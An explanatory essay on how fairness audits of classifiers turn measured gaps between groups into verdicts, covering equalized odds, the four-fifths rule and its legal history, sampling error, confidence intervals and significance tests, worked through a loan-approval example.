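# Fairness cut-offs: how a numerical gap decides whether a classifier is called fair, and how easily the verdict changes

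## What a fairness gap is and how it becomes a verdict

A classifier is a procedure, usually a computer model, that sorts cases into classes. It might approve or refuse loan applications, or flag patients for extra care. Companies, regulators and researchers audit classifiers for fairness between groups of people, most often between the sexes or between racial groups. In a common form of audit, the auditor runs the classifier on a sample of cases, measures how differently it treats two groups, and compares this difference, called the fairness gap, with a fixed number, called the cut-off, such as 0.1. The auditor's verdict is that the classifier is fair if the gap is below the cut-off and unfair if it is above.

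Take a lender whose classifier approves or refuses loans, and an auditor who tests it on 1,200 people, 1,000 of them from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group would repay a loan and half would not. (The example supposes that the auditor knows which half is which. A real lender learns this only about the people it lends to.)

| | Would repay | Approvals among them | Would not repay | Approvals among them |
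|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| Group B | 100 | 71 | 100 | 25 |

Every fairness gap below comes from these eight counts.

### From counts to gaps

The simplest comparison uses only the groups' selection rates and ignores who would repay. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable prediction, which here is an approval. The rate is 0.50 in group A (500 of 1,000) and 0.48 in group B (96 of 200). The statistical parity difference is one group's rate minus the other's, or −0.02 for B measured against A. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group, or 0.96 for B. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, notes that equal selection rates go by several names, of which "demographic parity" is the most common.

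A difference and a ratio can give different impressions of the same data. The online teaching text *Group Fairness Metrics* trains a hiring model on synthetic applicants, and the model selects about 23% of men, 15% of women and 11% of non-binary applicants. With more than two groups, auditors usually compare the highest rate with the lowest. The difference here is 0.12, just over a cut-off of 0.1, while the ratio is 0.48, far below the four-fifths (0.8) that many auditors ask for. When a model selects few people from every group, a small difference can go with a ratio far below 1.

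Selection rates also say nothing about mistakes. For that an auditor has to separate the people who would repay (the actual positives) from those who would not (the actual negatives). The true positive rate is the share of actual positives whom the classifier approves: 400 of 500 in group A, or 0.80, and 71 of 100 in group B, or 0.71. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives whom it approves: 0.20 in A and 0.25 in B. The equalized-odds difference combines the two comparisons by keeping the larger absolute gap. In the notation of Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a study of audits for clinical risk models,

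EOD(A, B) = max(|TPR_A − TPR_B|, |FPR_A − FPR_B|).

For the loan classifier this is the larger of 0.09 and 0.05, so 0.09.

The loan classifier therefore looks nearly even by selection rate but noticeably uneven by equalized odds. Out of every 100 applicants who would repay, it approves nine fewer in group B than in group A, and out of every 100 who would not repay, it approves five more. The extra approvals partly offset the missing ones, so the selection rates differ by only 0.02. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would miss most of the shortfall in approvals for B's creditworthy applicants.

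Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), partly because a perfect classifier, one that approved exactly the people who would repay, always satisfies it. That classifier would fail demographic parity wherever the groups repay at different rates. Whether this counts against the classifier or the measure depends on why one thinks the rates differ, and choosing a cut-off doesn't resolve that question.

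### The decision threshold and the cut-off

The decision threshold and the fairness cut-off are easy to confuse in an audit. Most classifiers compute a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and predict "positive" when the score exceeds the decision threshold. The lender chooses this threshold, and moving it changes who gets a loan. The auditor chooses the cut-off used to judge whether the classifier is fair, so moving it affects only the verdict.

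The tutorial *Fairness-Aware Classification* shows how strongly the decision threshold affects the rates. It trains a model on records of US defendants to predict who will reoffend. With a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, the equalized-odds difference between African-American and Caucasian defendants was 0.23. The tutorial then raised the threshold to 0.59 for African-American defendants only. On records the model had not trained on, their false positive rate fell from 0.28 to 0.14 and the equalized-odds difference fell to 0.03. However, the share of African-American reoffenders whom the model missed rose from 0.40 to 0.60.

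The literature does not use "cutoff" and "threshold" consistently. Roy and colleagues write "cutoff" for the number inside the classifier, while many other authors write "threshold" for the auditor's number. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, separate the two numbers clearly. They fix each model's decision threshold before scoring any test record, then compare the gaps with 0.05, which they describe as "a diagnostic criterion, not a fairness standard".

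### Why auditors do not simply ask for equality

Equalized odds originally had no cut-off. Hardt and colleagues required groups to have exactly the same true positive rate and exactly the same false positive rate. They could require exact equality because they reasoned about a whole population whose rates they took as known. They argued that, with two groups and two outcomes, samples give very accurate estimates of everything required by the definition, provided the groups are reasonably balanced, so they chose to "ignore the effect of finite sample perturbations".

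An auditor with a sample of 1,200 people will almost always find some gap between two groups, even if the classifier treats them identically. Suppose that in both populations it approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, and that the sample from group A matches those rates exactly. The sample from group B will match too only if exactly 80 of its 100 repayers and exactly 20 of its 100 non-repayers are approved. Each of these has a chance of about one in ten, and both together about one in a hundred. If 401 of group A's 500 repayers were approved instead of 400, no whole number of approvals among group B's 100 repayers could match that rate.

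Error rates that are equalized across groups on one dataset may not stay equal on another. In a second experiment, *Fairness-Aware Classification* used an automatic method to pick decision thresholds that equalized both error rates across groups. The gaps were below 0.01 on the training records, but the equalized-odds difference was 0.08 on new records.

Exact equality also has drawbacks. According to Fairlearn, matching the groups exactly typically requires giving each group two decision thresholds and picking between them at random, so two people with identical applications may get different answers. For equalized odds, the procedure can also worsen predictions for the better-served group without improving them for anyone else. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) draws the usual conclusion from the literature that a gap of exactly zero is not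 a desirable target because it sacrifices too much accuracy, and that the acceptable gap depends on the application and on policy. In its example, an allowance of 0.05 makes rates of 60% and 56% acceptable, but not 60% and 52%.

Practitioners compare the gap with a cut-off. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, treats a difference in selection rates below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, but calls this a research convention with no legal force in any of the fields the study covers. A table in the documentation for the software toolkit Holistic AI follows the same convention, giving a "Fair Area" of −0.1 to 0.1 for statistical parity and 0.8 to 1.2 for the ratio.

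The loan classifier has an equalized-odds difference of 0.09, so it is fair at a cut-off of 0.10 and unfair at 0.05. If it had refused two more of group B's repayers, so that 69 of them got loans instead of 71, the gap would have been 0.11. Changing two of the 1,200 decisions would therefore have made the classifier unfair at 0.10 as well.

This fragility also appears in a large, real dataset. Zhang and Chu used a language model to classify 20,000 people in census data as employed or not, and compared men with women. At full precision, the model had an equalized-odds difference of 0.0515 and failed a cut-off of 0.05. When they ran it in a compressed 8-bit format, which companies use to save computing power, the difference was 0.0394 and it passed. They do not conclude that the compressed model is fairer. It also classified more people as employed, 54% against 45%, and sampling chance alone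 could have produced the change in the gap.

### The observed gap and the true gap

The 0.09 is an observed gap, which describes only the 1,200 people tested. The lender and its applicants presumably care more about the true gap, which an auditor would find by testing the classifier on the whole population those people came from. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, draw this distinction for any performance measure calculated by group. Each group has a true rate that nobody observes, and sample rates vary around it by chance, much as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads.

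The standard error measures how wide the scatter is. It is the typical distance between an observed gap and the true gap that is due to chance in sampling. For a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, which come from n₁ and n₂ people, the formula is

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

Each group contributes one term, which shrinks as the number of people in the group grows. For the true positive rates of the loan classifier, group A contributes 0.80 × 0.20 / 500, or 0.00032, and group B contributes 0.71 × 0.29 / 100, or about 0.00206. The square root of the sum is about 0.049. Nearly nine-tenths of the sum comes from group B, so testing more people from group A would hardly reduce the square root.

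n₂ is 100, not 200, because a true positive rate counts only people who would repay. As Roy and colleagues point out, the sample size that matters is therefore the number of actual positives in the smaller group. An audit with thousands of records can still depend on a few dozen people, for example when the outcome is a rare disease.

The usual 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed gap. Here that is 0.09 plus or minus about 0.096, or roughly −0.01 to 0.19, where a negative gap would mean that the classifier approves B's repayers more often than A's. The interval contains 0 and both cut-offs, 0.05 and 0.10. The sample is compatible with a classifier that treats repayers in both groups alike, and about equally compatible with one whose true gap is nearly twice the laxer cut-off.

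The "95%" describes the method. If auditors drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. This does not mean that the true gap has a 95% chance of lying between −0.01 and 0.19. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that any particular interval either contains the true value or does not, and that attaching a probability to it requires further assumptions about which values were likely beforehand. About 83% of the gaps observed in repeat studies of the same size would fall inside this interval, not 95%, because each new sample also varies randomly. Values near 0.09 fit the data better than those near the ends of the interval.

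Experienced researchers make these mistakes too. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals understand such results. One of the studies gave 562 Dutch students and researchers six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. Experience made practically no difference. Researchers later criticised the questionnaire, but other surveys also found high error rates. If an auditor prints an interval in a report, many readers will probably mistake it for a probability.

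The interval also depends on assumptions that the calculation cannot test. The sample must be roughly a random draw from the population of interest, and last year's applicants at one branch may not be. The auditor must also have chosen the comparison before looking at the results. If an auditor measures the gap for ten pairs of groups and reports only the widest, chance will tend to have enlarged that gap, and the ordinary formula does not correct for this.

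Even with two groups, the equalized-odds difference has a version of this problem. The interval above is for the gap in true positive rates only. The equalized-odds difference is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, ignoring sign, so chance can push it above zero but not below. Lum and colleagues show that most common summary measures of disparity overstate the true disparity for this sort of reason, especially when some groups are small. In the loan example, if the classifier had a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 in both populations, samples of these sizes would still give an average equalized-odds difference of about 0.05, as large as the stricter cut-off.

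### Four views on what should decide

People who work on fairness audits disagree about how to reach a verdict when the observed gap is 0.09 and the true gap is this uncertain. The most common view is that the auditor should compare the observed gap with a fixed cut-off chosen in advance, and pass or fail the classifier on that basis. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose a significance test instead, which would call a classifier unfair only if such a large observed gap would be improbable were the true gap zero. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) starts from a tolerance, the largest true gap regarded as acceptable. The auditor uses an interval or a test to judge whether the true gap exceeds the tolerance, and may answer "undecided" when there is too little data. Others, including Fairlearn, hold that no single number should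 decide, because fairness depends on the harms a system can do to people in the setting where it operates.

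## The view that a fixed cut-off should decide

People who favour a fixed cut-off want the auditor to choose a number before the audit, compare the observed gap with it, and report the result. The best-known number is four-fifths, which comes from a US employment rule of the 1970s. The officials who wrote that rule gave the number a smaller role than many auditors of classifiers now do, and they included exceptions that people usually omit when they apply the number elsewhere.

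### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover tests, interviews and any other method employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. The agencies were the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, the Civil Service Commission, and the Departments of Labor and Justice. Under section 4D (EEOC, 1978), if any race, sex or ethnic group has a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will "generally" treat this as evidence of "adverse impact". If the rate is above four-fifths, they generally will not.

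The agencies gave an example in a 1979 set of questions and answers, the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*. An employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other three rates by the highest gives impact ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the American Indian ratio indicates adverse impact, because a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes.

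Adverse impact counts as unlawful discrimination only if the employer cannot justify the procedure that causes it. Justifying a procedure normally means validating it, by producing evidence that it predicts or measures job performance. A ratio below four-fifths therefore requires the employer to justify the procedure, but an employer without adverse impact does not have to validate anything. The agencies also denied that the rule tolerates "up to 20% discrimination". They wrote that it supplies a basis for "an initial inference", and other evidence can prove discrimination whatever the ratio.

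The overview to the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* calls the four-fifths cut-off a "rule of thumb" and a "practical device" for keeping the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies. It gives no reason for preferring 80% to 75% or 90%. Dan Biddle, a consultant on employment testing, traces the number in *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005) to a panel that advised California's fair employment commission in the early 1970s. By his account, some members wanted 70% and others 90%, and they compromised on 80%. Many had also wanted a statistical test as the main step, but the staff who would enforce the rule could not be expected to run one.

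Section 4D has exceptions in both directions. A gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. In the agencies' example, a policy of rejecting anyone who has an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic whites nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, well above four-fifths. The agencies would still find adverse impact. National statistics cover enough people to make the difference statistically significant, and the agencies regarded it as practically significant because Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. They gave no numerical threshold for "practically significant" in their answer, so applying this exception requires judgement.

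A gap that fails the rule may likewise not count if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has produced an unusual pool of applicants. An employer that recruits widely among women, for instance, may attract so many that it hires a smaller share of them, and so fail the rule because of its effort. Conversely, an employer whose past conduct has given it a bad reputation can escape scrutiny if that reputation keeps most members of a group from applying and the few who do apply have a good selection rate. For these reasons the agencies warned against applying the rule automatically.

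### Small numbers and the one-person check

A few of the 1979 answers deal with small samples. In one example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%). The impact ratio is 0.75, which fails. The agencies still would not assume adverse impact without other evidence, because one more Black hire and one fewer white hire would have put white applicants at the disadvantage, with rates of 18.75% for white applicants and 20% for Black applicants.

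The EEOC and the other agencies drew a general check from this. They considered it inappropriate to demand validation or take enforcement action if choosing one different person for one job would turn adverse impact against a group into a higher selection rate for that group. In another of their examples that meets this condition, an employer picks 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.67. If one of the men's jobs went to a woman instead, the rates would be 10% for men and 20% for women.

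The check is easy to do by hand, but it protects employers only when samples are very small. If every count in the agencies' main example were doubled, the employer would hire 32 of 160 white applicants and 6 of 40 Black applicants, with the same rates and ratio as before. Moving one job from a white applicant to a Black applicant would then give rates of 19.4% and 17.5%. The white rate would still be higher, so the check would no longer protect the employer. Yet the observed gap of 5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 6.5 points, and chance could easily have produced it.

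The agencies could fall back on a broader principle of not assuming adverse impact where the difference could well be due to chance. Under Section 4D, they could also consider evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. A lower rate that persisted over time would count against the employer even if each year's numbers were small.

Given all this, the agencies might have been expected to use a significance test throughout. They explained why they did not. When an employer selects few people, even a large real difference will probably fail a test at the usual 0.05 level, so a rule that waited for significance would let many real disparities through. They reserved the calculation for employers who make large numbers of selections, where a difference too small to fail the four-fifths rule might still be real and important. (How often the four-fifths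 rule itself errs depends heavily on sample size, and simulations can measure this.)

### Where the rule stands in law

Federal agencies use the guidelines to enforce Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court held that an employer can violate Title VII without intending to, by using a requirement that disadvantages one group and has too little to do with the job. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

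On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further and concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office mainly argues that an employer who is liable for unequal results, whatever its intentions, has a reason to make decisions by race until the results look equal. Its leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself discrimination.

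The office read Title VII as allowing disparate-impact liability only for practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. On this reading, a plaintiff must show that a particular practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one, while the employer need only show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The office also objected to the burden of validation, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for one kind of validity study. It still allowed statistics as one piece of evidence of intent.

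This argument does not depend on the figure of 80%. An employer would feel much the same pressure under a 70% or 90% rule, and the office would presumably object to either if liability followed from effects alone. Someone who accepts the opinion in full could still use four-fifths to decide which classifiers deserve a closer look, and rejecting the opinion is not a reason to prefer four-fifths to any other number.

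The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers. SIOP (2025), the professional society of industrial and organizational psychologists, had already argued against withdrawing the guidelines, saying that managers could then interpret "merit" as they pleased and employers would lose a resource for choosing good tests.

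Agencies have begun to act on the opinion. OPM, the federal personnel office that succeeded the Civil Service Commission, removed the guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related. The change took effect on 31 July (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*) and has little practical effect on private employers. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' arrest and conviction records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The agencies had used arrest records in 1979 to show how a small gap could matter.

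The EEOC also plans to withdraw the guidelines themselves, in two steps. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives the timetable as of July. The commission projected that a final rule rescinding the interpretive part, which includes the validation framework, would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The record-keeping requirements were to go through a separate proposal with public comment. The two parts are handled separately because Title VII lets the commission issue binding rules only on procedure, records and reporting, as the EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan. By October the commission had sent the rescission to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the EEOC's four-fifths rule formally remains in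 place.

The EEOC's withdrawal of the guidelines would not change how other agencies interpret and apply them. In mid-June, the Labor Department's copy, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, was still in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. Disparate-impact liability would remain in the statute, and as the National Law Review points out, private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce it. Some states and cities also require bias audits of automated hiring tools under their own laws. It is unclear whether courts would still treat the guidelines' principles of validation as persuasive.

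### From a hiring rule to a software default

Computer scientists had by then adopted the number. In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, Feldman, Friedler, Moeller and colleagues (2015) turned the four-fifths rule into a mathematical definition. They defined a dataset of decisions as having disparate impact if the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the other group's is 0.8 or less. They wanted to know whether someone could inspect a dataset and certify that no classifier trained on it would fail this test.

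Their answer links unfair selection to guessing. Suppose a classifier selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and fails the test. It must then select at least β/0.8, or 1.25β, of the other group. Now run the decisions backwards and use them to guess which group people belong to: guess "disadvantaged" for everyone the classifier rejects and "other" for everyone it selects. This guess is wrong for a share β of the disadvantaged group, and for at most 1 − 1.25β of the other group. The average of the two error rates is therefore at most

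(β + 1 − 1.25β)/2 = 1/2 − β/8.

Guessing people's groups by tossing a coin gives an average error of 1/2. If a classifier selects 40% of the disadvantaged group (β = 0.4) and fails the four-fifths rule, an observer can use its decisions to guess people's groups with an average error of 0.45 or less. So if no method can guess the groups from the data that well, no classifier that uses only those data can select 40% of the disadvantaged group and fail the rule.

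The same steps work for any cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.9 instead of 0.8, the 8 in the formula becomes 18. Feldman and colleagues took the four-fifths cut-off from the law, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer it.

Software toolkits then turned such numbers into defaults. IBM released AI Fairness 360, an open-source collection of fairness measures, in 2018. Its online demonstration treats a classifier as fair if the impact ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25 and the statistical parity difference is between −0.1 and 0.1. The demonstration does not derive these ranges, but the upper limit of the first is 1 divided by 0.8, which makes the verdict the same whichever group's rate the auditor uses as the numerator.

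The band from −0.1 to 0.1 has no comparable legal origin. It matches the four-fifths rule only when the higher selection rate is 50%. Narla, who uses the band, calls it a research convention. It may have been chosen only because 0.1 is a round number and easy to remember.

Conventions also change as people copy them. The band of 0.8 to 1.2 in Holistic AI's documentation looks almost the same as IBM's, but it is not symmetrical, so the verdict can depend on which group the auditor lists first. If a classifier selects 41% of women and 50% of men, women's rate divided by men's is 0.82, which is inside the band, while men's rate divided by women's is 1.22, which is outside it.

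A more serious loss is that a toolkit's band keeps only the number and omits the exceptions. It leaves out Section 4D's guidance for officials on small samples, small gaps that affect many people, and unusual applicants, as well as the guidelines' instructions for employers who fail.

### Official numbers outside employment

Regulators in other fields have chosen different cut-offs. In 2022 the Justice Department settled a lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook, over how its software delivered housing advertisements. The parties later agreed on targets for the difference, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity, between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. By the end of 2023 Meta was to bring the difference by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, and the difference by estimated race or ethnicity to 10% or less for 81.0% of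 them. The 10% is a round number, but the shares look like estimates of what Meta's engineers could achieve. If the parties had based them on how much disparity is acceptable, it would be odd to set a lower share for race than for sex.

In a September 2023 draft rule, Colorado's insurance regulator proposed that life insurers compare approval rates between groups of applicants sorted by estimated race. An insurer would have to investigate further only if the difference was statistically significant and at least five percentage points. The 1978 guidelines, by contrast, considered statistical significance only in exceptions to their usual rule.

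These numbers differ partly because they serve different purposes. Officials use four-fifths to decide when to ask an employer for evidence, an insurer would use Colorado's five points to decide when to keep testing, and Meta's 10% was part of a promise to a court. An auditor who uses one of them for a final verdict on fairness needs a further reason to think it suits that purpose.

### How good is the case for a fixed number?

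Supporters of fixed cut-offs can argue first that announcing the number in advance prevents an auditor from choosing it to get a particular verdict. An auditor who already knows that the loan classifier's equalized-odds difference is 0.09 could set the cut-off at 0.10 to please the lender or at 0.05 to embarrass it. This works only if the auditor also fixes the measure in advance, because otherwise the lender can report the classifier's impact ratio of 0.96 and leave out equalized odds.

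Announcing the number, however, lets the people under audit aim at it. Before 1978, the agencies saw some employers keep a test with an adverse impact on minorities but hire enough of the minority applicants who passed to bring their overall ratio up to four-fifths. Employee representatives objected that this did nothing for the applicants whom the test had wrongly excluded, since rights belong to individuals. The EEOC and its partners left the legal question to the courts and decided that they would usually direct their resources to other employers. A lender could do something similar by approving more of group B's applicants who will not repay. This would bring its selection rates closer together without helping group B's creditworthy applicants. The Office of Legal Counsel's worry about race-based decisions is another version of this problem, which applies to any measure that carries a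 penalty.

A single number is also meant to treat everyone alike, and a large bank and a small one do face the same 0.8. But the small bank's observed gap will vary more by chance, so the small bank is more likely to fail when its true gap is zero. The 1978 rule did not cover all groups equally either. The agencies required no annual check for groups below 2% of the relevant labour force or workforce, and no comparison of combined groups such as Black women and white men. They thought a neutral procedure with no impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have an impact on a combination of the two. An auditor with enough data could test that guess.

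Ease of calculation was a strong argument for a fixed cut-off in 1978, when an official could apply the four-fifths rule with a list of applicants and long division. It is a weaker argument now because software that computes an impact ratio can compute a standard error just as fast. The hard part of an audit is finding out who belongs to which group and who would have repaid, and a fixed cut-off requires that information as much as any other rule does. The remaining argument for a fixed cut-off is that almost anyone can understand a ratio, whereas even researchers often misread confidence intervals.

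The better argument for a fixed cut-off is that its verdict depends on the size of the gap. Suppose a lender approves 50.0% of 500,000 applicants from one group and 49.7% of 500,000 from another. The difference is three standard errors from zero, so a significance test would flag it, but the impact ratio is 0.994 and few people would call the lender unfair on that basis. The lender would pass under a fixed cut-off, which is the right result if the harm is as small as the gap.

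The size of a gap, however, depends on whether it is measured in approvals or refusals. In the loan example, group B's creditworthy applicants get loans 0.89 times as often as group A's, which would pass a four-fifths rule. They are refused 1.45 times as often (29% against 20%), which sounds much worse. Both ratios describe the same decisions, and the arrest-record example shows that the agencies were willing to look at refusals when the problem did not show in approvals. The cut-off also applies only to the observed gap, and the true gap may be much smaller or larger.

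That would matter less if auditors used the number as the agencies intended, as a screen for closer inquiry, because the inquiry could correct some of the screen's mistakes. But only employers that fail the screen get a second look. An employer that fails by chance can produce more data or validate its test, while one that passes by chance will usually hear nothing more. False alarms are therefore much more likely to be corrected than missed disparities. The agencies also allow for small but significant gaps, but this helps catch missed disparities only when samples are large.

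A fixed cut-off could wrongly pass or wrongly fail the loan classifier. At a cut-off of 0.10 it passes and nobody investigates, although its true gap could well be 0.15. At 0.05 it fails. The one-person check, applied to approvals of creditworthy applicants, would not reverse that verdict, because the lender would have to move eight approvals from group A to group B before group B had the higher rate. Yet the sample is also compatible with a true gap of zero.

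## The view that a significance test should replace the cut-off

The loan classifier's gap of 0.09 may reflect a real difference in how it treats creditworthy applicants, or it may be due to chance in who was sampled. People who favour a significance test think the auditor should address this uncertainty before calling the classifier unfair. The auditor starts from the null hypothesis that the true gap is zero and calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the sample's if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions were true. If the p-value is below alpha, a level chosen in advance and usually set at 0.05, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and reports a disparity; otherwise, the classifier passes.

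### Jury lists, teachers and hiring tests

American courts used this reasoning decades before anyone applied it to classifiers. In 1977 the Supreme Court heard the case of Rodrigo Partida, whom a grand jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, had indicted. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population, but only 339 of the 870 people summoned for grand jury service over 11 years. Random selection would have produced about 688. The count would vary from one random draw to another, and its standard deviation, the typical size of that variation, is

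√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12.

The shortfall was therefore about 29 standard deviations. In a footnote to *Castaneda v. Partida*, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, the justices wrote that, as a general rule for large samples, a social scientist would doubt that selection was random if the difference exceeded "two or three" standard deviations.

This is a loose rule. Random selection produces a difference of more than two standard deviations, in either direction, about 4.6% of the time, and more than three about 0.3% of the time. Which number the Court meant didn't matter in this case, because the shortfall was 29 standard deviations.

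The evidence was less clear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), decided three months later. A school district outside St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 were Black. The government compared this with the whole St. Louis area, where 15.4% of teachers were Black. At that rate, about 62 of the hires would have been Black. The district wanted to leave out the city, which was trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black. Without the city, the rate was 5.7% and the expected number about 23. The shortfall was more than six standard deviations by the government's comparison and less than two by the district's. The justices sent the case back for the trial court to decide which comparison was right, and added that statistical proof does not require precise calculations of significance.

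Justice Stevens dissented. One of his clerks had calculated that random hiring would produce a disparity as large as 15 against 23 only about 5% of the time. That sounds more damning than "less than two standard deviations", but the two descriptions are compatible if the clerk counted only shortfalls. Including equally large surpluses would roughly double the probability.

Later courts sometimes treated the loose rule as a strict cut-off. In the Louisiana case *Hanson Joseph Boykins v. Ross Maggio, Jr., Warden, Louisiana State Penitentiary*, a federal appeals court considered a group of 192 jurors that included 17 Black jurors, when random selection would have produced about 27. The judges rounded the standard deviation up to 5, calculated a difference of exactly two standard deviations, and did not find it suspect. Without the rounding, the difference would have been slightly more than two.

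Shoben (1978), in *Differential Pass-Fail Rates in Employment Testing*, proposed that courts assess differences in hiring pass rates with a significance test for two independent proportions. She criticised the four-fifths rule as it stood in an earlier set of federal guidelines, and Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, quote her as calling it "an ill-conceived resolution" of the problem. She objected that the rule ignores sample size and that it uses only the ratio of two pass rates, which leaves out the size of the difference between them. Pass rates of 1.5% and 2% give the same ratio, 0.75, as pass rates of 60% and 80%.

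A significance test addresses her complaint about sample size. In the agencies' example of an employer that hires 20% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants, the gap could easily be due to chance with 100 applicants, but with 2,000 it is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. The test is less help with her complaint about magnitude, because a p-value combines the size of the gap with the size of the sample, and a reader can't work out either one from the p-value alone.

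### Intervals for the impact ratio

In *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018) applied this approach to classifiers while keeping the four-fifths cut-off. They worked out how the observed impact ratio varies around the true one in large samples, which lets an auditor put a confidence interval around the ratio.

The interval often makes little difference. In a well-known set of census records, women were 0.36 times as likely as men to have a high income, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.39, well below 0.8. The interval did matter for a dataset of German loan decisions, where the ratio by applicants' origin was 0.77, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87. The bank fails the four-fifths rule, but the data are compatible with a true ratio above 0.8, and Besse and colleagues conclude that the data cannot show discrimination.

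That conclusion depends on the choice of null hypothesis. The formal test in the same paper takes as its null hypothesis that the ratio is at or below the chosen level, so the classifier's defenders must produce the evidence. The German data would not let them reject that hypothesis either, so the bank would not be cleared. An auditor who tested for equal rates instead would find against the bank, because the interval does not contain 1.

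### A test that adapts to the size of the group

The test by Ferrara and colleagues drops the cut-off altogether. They were concerned mainly with groups defined by several attributes at once, such as Black women over 50, which are often tiny even in a large dataset. A fixed cut-off treats a group of 10 in the same way as a group of 10,000. Their procedure compares the selection rate in a group with the rate among everyone outside it, as follows:

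1. Count the favourable and unfavourable predictions inside the group and outside it, which gives four counts.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, use the Wald test, a standard test for large samples.
3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian test based on the Dirichlet-multinomial model.
4. Report the estimated gap, a 95% interval and a p-value (or its Bayesian counterpart), and declare a violation if the hypothesis of zero gap is rejected at level alpha.

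For the Wald test, the auditor divides the observed gap by its standard error to get a number z. If the true gap is zero and the sample is large, z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The p-value is the area under the two tails of the curve beyond z:

p = 2(1 − Φ(|z|)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With alpha at 0.05, the auditor rejects whenever the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

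A significance test is unreliable for small groups because the auditor has to estimate the standard error from the same few people. A group's contribution to it is p(1 − p)/n, which is zero if everyone in the group gets the same prediction. One group in the census data contained only two girls under 18, who both got the same prediction. The Wald interval for their gap ran from −0.204 to −0.192, about one percentage point wide, which is too narrow for a group of two. Bootstrapping, which redraws the sample many times from the data at hand, gave the same interval because redrawing two identical predictions only produces more of them.

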